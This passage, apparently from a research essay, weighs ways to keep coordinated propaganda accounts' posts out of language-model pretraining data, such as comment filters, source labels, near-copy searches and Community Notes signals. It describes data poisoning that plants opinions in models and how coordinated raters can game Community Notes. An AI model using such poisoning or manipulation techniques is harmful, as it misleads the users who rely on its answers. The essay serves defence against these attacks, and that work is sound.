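The first filter treats comments separately from the rest of the page, either removing them or applying stricter rules to them. This loses little data, since only 3.4% of the crawled pages in the sample had comments and the articles would stay. It keeps out all fake comments on news sites if the software recognises every comment section. It doesn't help with forums or social media, where users' posts are the main content.

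The second filter gives less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. These pages make up about 23% of the pages with comments, or 0.8% of all crawled pages, so even dropping them all would lose little text. Almost 80% of them use WordPress. But an operator who registers an account can still post on the other pages with comments.

The third filter compares copies of the same page from different dates and flags pages where new comments have appeared. Genuine readers also comment after publication, so new comments are only weak evidence. The comparison may be more useful for finding comments that have disappeared from the later copy, since a moderator may have removed them and the developer can drop them too. The same check would catch Wikipedia vandalism that volunteers had already reverted.

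A crawler can also block known propaganda sites. DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl for them before training, because a developer can block a site from a chatbot's searches at any time but can't easily remove its text from a trained model. Filtering beforehand is certainly easier than fixing the model later, but DFRLab probably goes too far in calling a full retrain the only remedy, since ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' models.

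### Marking sources instead of removing them

Filters that delete text lose whatever is useful in it. A developer can instead keep the text and tell the model where it came from.

Language models normally get no information about where a text came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in language models, argues that they have to tell sources apart mostly by style. Style is a poor defence against posts that a language model wrote to sound like ordinary people.

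Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, show why a label helps, using a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model has to guess the source $f$ from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_f p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, f)\; p(f \mid \text{text})$$

A few sentences that sound like Reddit make the model more likely to continue like Reddit. With a label $f$, it can predict directly from $p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, f)$.

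In the local dispute, suppose that genuine posts are evenly split and the operation writes 59% of all posts, every one on the same side. A model that reproduced the unlabelled text would favour that side 79% of the time. If the developer had labelled the operation's accounts and asked the model to answer in the style of the other accounts, it would favour that side 50% of the time. This is the ideal case, because it requires the developer to know which accounts to label and the model to keep the two sources completely separate.

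*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that source labels work in ordinary pretraining. They put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched one trained without the labels on 50% more text.

The labels also changed the model's behaviour after training. The model scored 60.9% on common-sense questions when the researchers put a trivia site's address before them, and 53.6% when they used the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Putting Wikipedia's address first greatly reduced toxic text. Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that a label helps mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Posts from X could therefore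 be labelled with a code for each account instead of a username.

This method needs a final training stage without labels. A model trained with labels throughout scored only 28.8% on a set of hard science questions when tested without labels, compared with 42.7% for a model trained without them. But the unlabelled stage is a weak point against coordinated accounts, because text has more influence late in training, so developers should keep doubtful posts out of it.

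Labels can affect how strongly a model absorbs a statement, as well as how it writes. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that matched invented aliases to famous people. One random string marked statements that agreed with the rest of the training data, and another marked statements that contradicted it. When the model later trained on new statements, it absorbed those marked with the first string more strongly than those marked with the second.

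The difference was small, though it grew with model size, and the model still absorbed some of what the unreliable source said. In one test, statements with a mark the model had never seen did even better than those with the reliable mark, which the researchers could not explain. That could be a problem on a platform, because operators can always open new accounts with no record. Putting all new accounts under one shared label would avoid giving each one a mark the model has never seen.

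*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that labels also help models learn useful facts when much of the training text is junk. When seven-eighths of the text was junk, models stored far fewer facts, but putting a special token in front of the useful text made up for part of the loss. The models learned to identify the useful sources without explicit instruction.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up training, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. This suggests labelling accounts or groups rather than scoring each post's reliability, though the study measured learning speed, not resistance to propaganda. *KoCo* (2026) instead describes where each text fits among kinds of knowledge, so that a model can distinguish a physics theorem from a passing social opinion.

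Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse at working out the context from a short prompt. This could matter for chatbots, because people often ask them short questions.

Some developers already label the pretraining text of large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model pretrained on text labeled with its type, language, subject area and source.

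Grok has a particular difficulty because it answers inside threads, where an operation's posts may be part of the prompt. Castillo and colleagues built a model with a separate channel for control signals, which text in the prompt can't overwrite. The model resisted hostile prompts better than comparable models. Its control signals describe the content of upcoming text rather than the text's origin, but a developer could try the same design with source labels.

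### Text that real people repeat

Every filter on origin has the same gap. Once a real person repeats an operation's claim, the new text comes from a genuine account.

Blocking known government and news domains would remove only 12% of the copies of Chinese state-coordinated media that Waight and colleagues found, reducing the copies' share of Chinese-language documents from 1.64% to about 1.44%. The remaining copies would still outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 36 to one.

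Suppose that real users on X write one post repeating a claim for every two that the operation writes. A filter that removes 80% of the operation's posts then leaves 47% of the posts that make the claim, because the real users' posts remain. Even a perfect filter leaves 33%.

The gap is smaller for operations that real people ignore. When coordinated posts in Ichikawa and colleagues' data drew large numbers of reactions, most of the reactions came from other coordinated accounts. An operation that persuades real people is harder to filter out, and filtering it is also harder to justify, because the people it convinced now hold the opinion it promoted.

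Searching for near-copies of known scripts, as Waight and colleagues did, would find many documents that a domain filter misses. It would also catch articles that quote the scripts to criticise them, so a developer should keep one copy or label the text instead of deleting every match.

### Community Notes as a quality signal

Community Notes, which lets X users add context to misleading posts, is another possible source of information. A developer could give less weight to posts with notes, or to accounts that often receive them.

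The system is harder to manipulate than a simple vote. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus*, it models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note fits the user's viewpoint. What remains, $i_n$, is the note's own quality, and X shows the note only if this passes a threshold, typically 0.40. Praise from one political camp mostly raises the viewpoint term, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree.

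Coordinated raters can still fake that support. Selvam and colleagues calculated that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They tested the core of the system without X's other protections, and X has since added more. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that hostile raters can also keep a targeted group's notes from appearing.

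Note writing has also become concentrated. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, told Indicator that people clearly value the AI notes. The notes still need approval from human raters, so this isn't the same kind of capture as fake ratings. But the people who run these eight programs now largely decide which posts and languages get notes, and a training filter based on the notes would reflect those choices.

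Notes are also too rare to remove much. About 145,000 notes reached "helpful" status in the four years to January 2025. Even if each had been attached to a different post by the example operation, they would have covered less than 0.1% of one year of its posts.

### Which filters have been tested on models

No published experiment appears to have compared a model trained on an operation's posts with one trained after filtering them out by suspension, coordination, account weight, age, payment, personhood or country. Graf and colleagues did not test their three proposals this way either. The estimates for these filters cover how much text they would remove, so any effect on a model's opinions is an inference.

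There is better evidence for filtering by content. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) trained small models on a collection in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly hurt their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the benefit came from removing toxicity rather than from having less text. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little.

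A test of a provenance filter also needs to control for the number of tweets removed. Researchers could train one model on data that includes the Internet Research Agency's tweets, a second on the same data after filtering, and a third on the original data with as many tweets removed at random as the filter removed. If the second model's values shift less than the third's, the difference came from which accounts the filter removed. Comparing the second model with a fourth, trained on none of the agency's tweets, would show how much of the shift remained after filtering.

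Researchers have tested source labels on trained models, but not against planted opinions. Models could also be trained to name the documents they learned from, which would help trace a slanted answer. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) showed that such training can work, using a small model and synthetic facts.

### What to adopt first

A developer that owns its platform could proceed in this order:

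1. Remove suspended accounts' posts from every copy of the data, and hold new posts back for a few months. The platform has already made the decisions, so this costs little.
2. Clean the text before deduplication, so that an added emoji doesn't save a copied post.
3. Limit each account to roughly one post a day. This works on undetected operations and accuses nobody.
4. Give linked accounts a shared limit, using the platform's private records, with age and country as supporting evidence. This addresses the operator's ability to buy more accounts.
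5. Label sources in the next full pretraining run, and keep doubtful posts out of the unlabelled last stage.
6. Give more weight to accounts with proof of personhood, once enough users have it.

Until the first four are in place, a cap on the platform's share is a reasonable stopgap, particularly for updates. Community Notes are worth using only as a minor signal about accounts.

A developer that only crawls the web should first label documents by domain, because the addresses are already in the data and the labels can also make training more efficient. Next, it should block known propaganda domains and search for copies of their articles, then treat comments separately. Comparing snapshots requires more storage and is less certain to help. A developer that licenses posts from a platform can also ask for a regular list of suspended accounts, which would give it the most useful filter that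 platform owners have.
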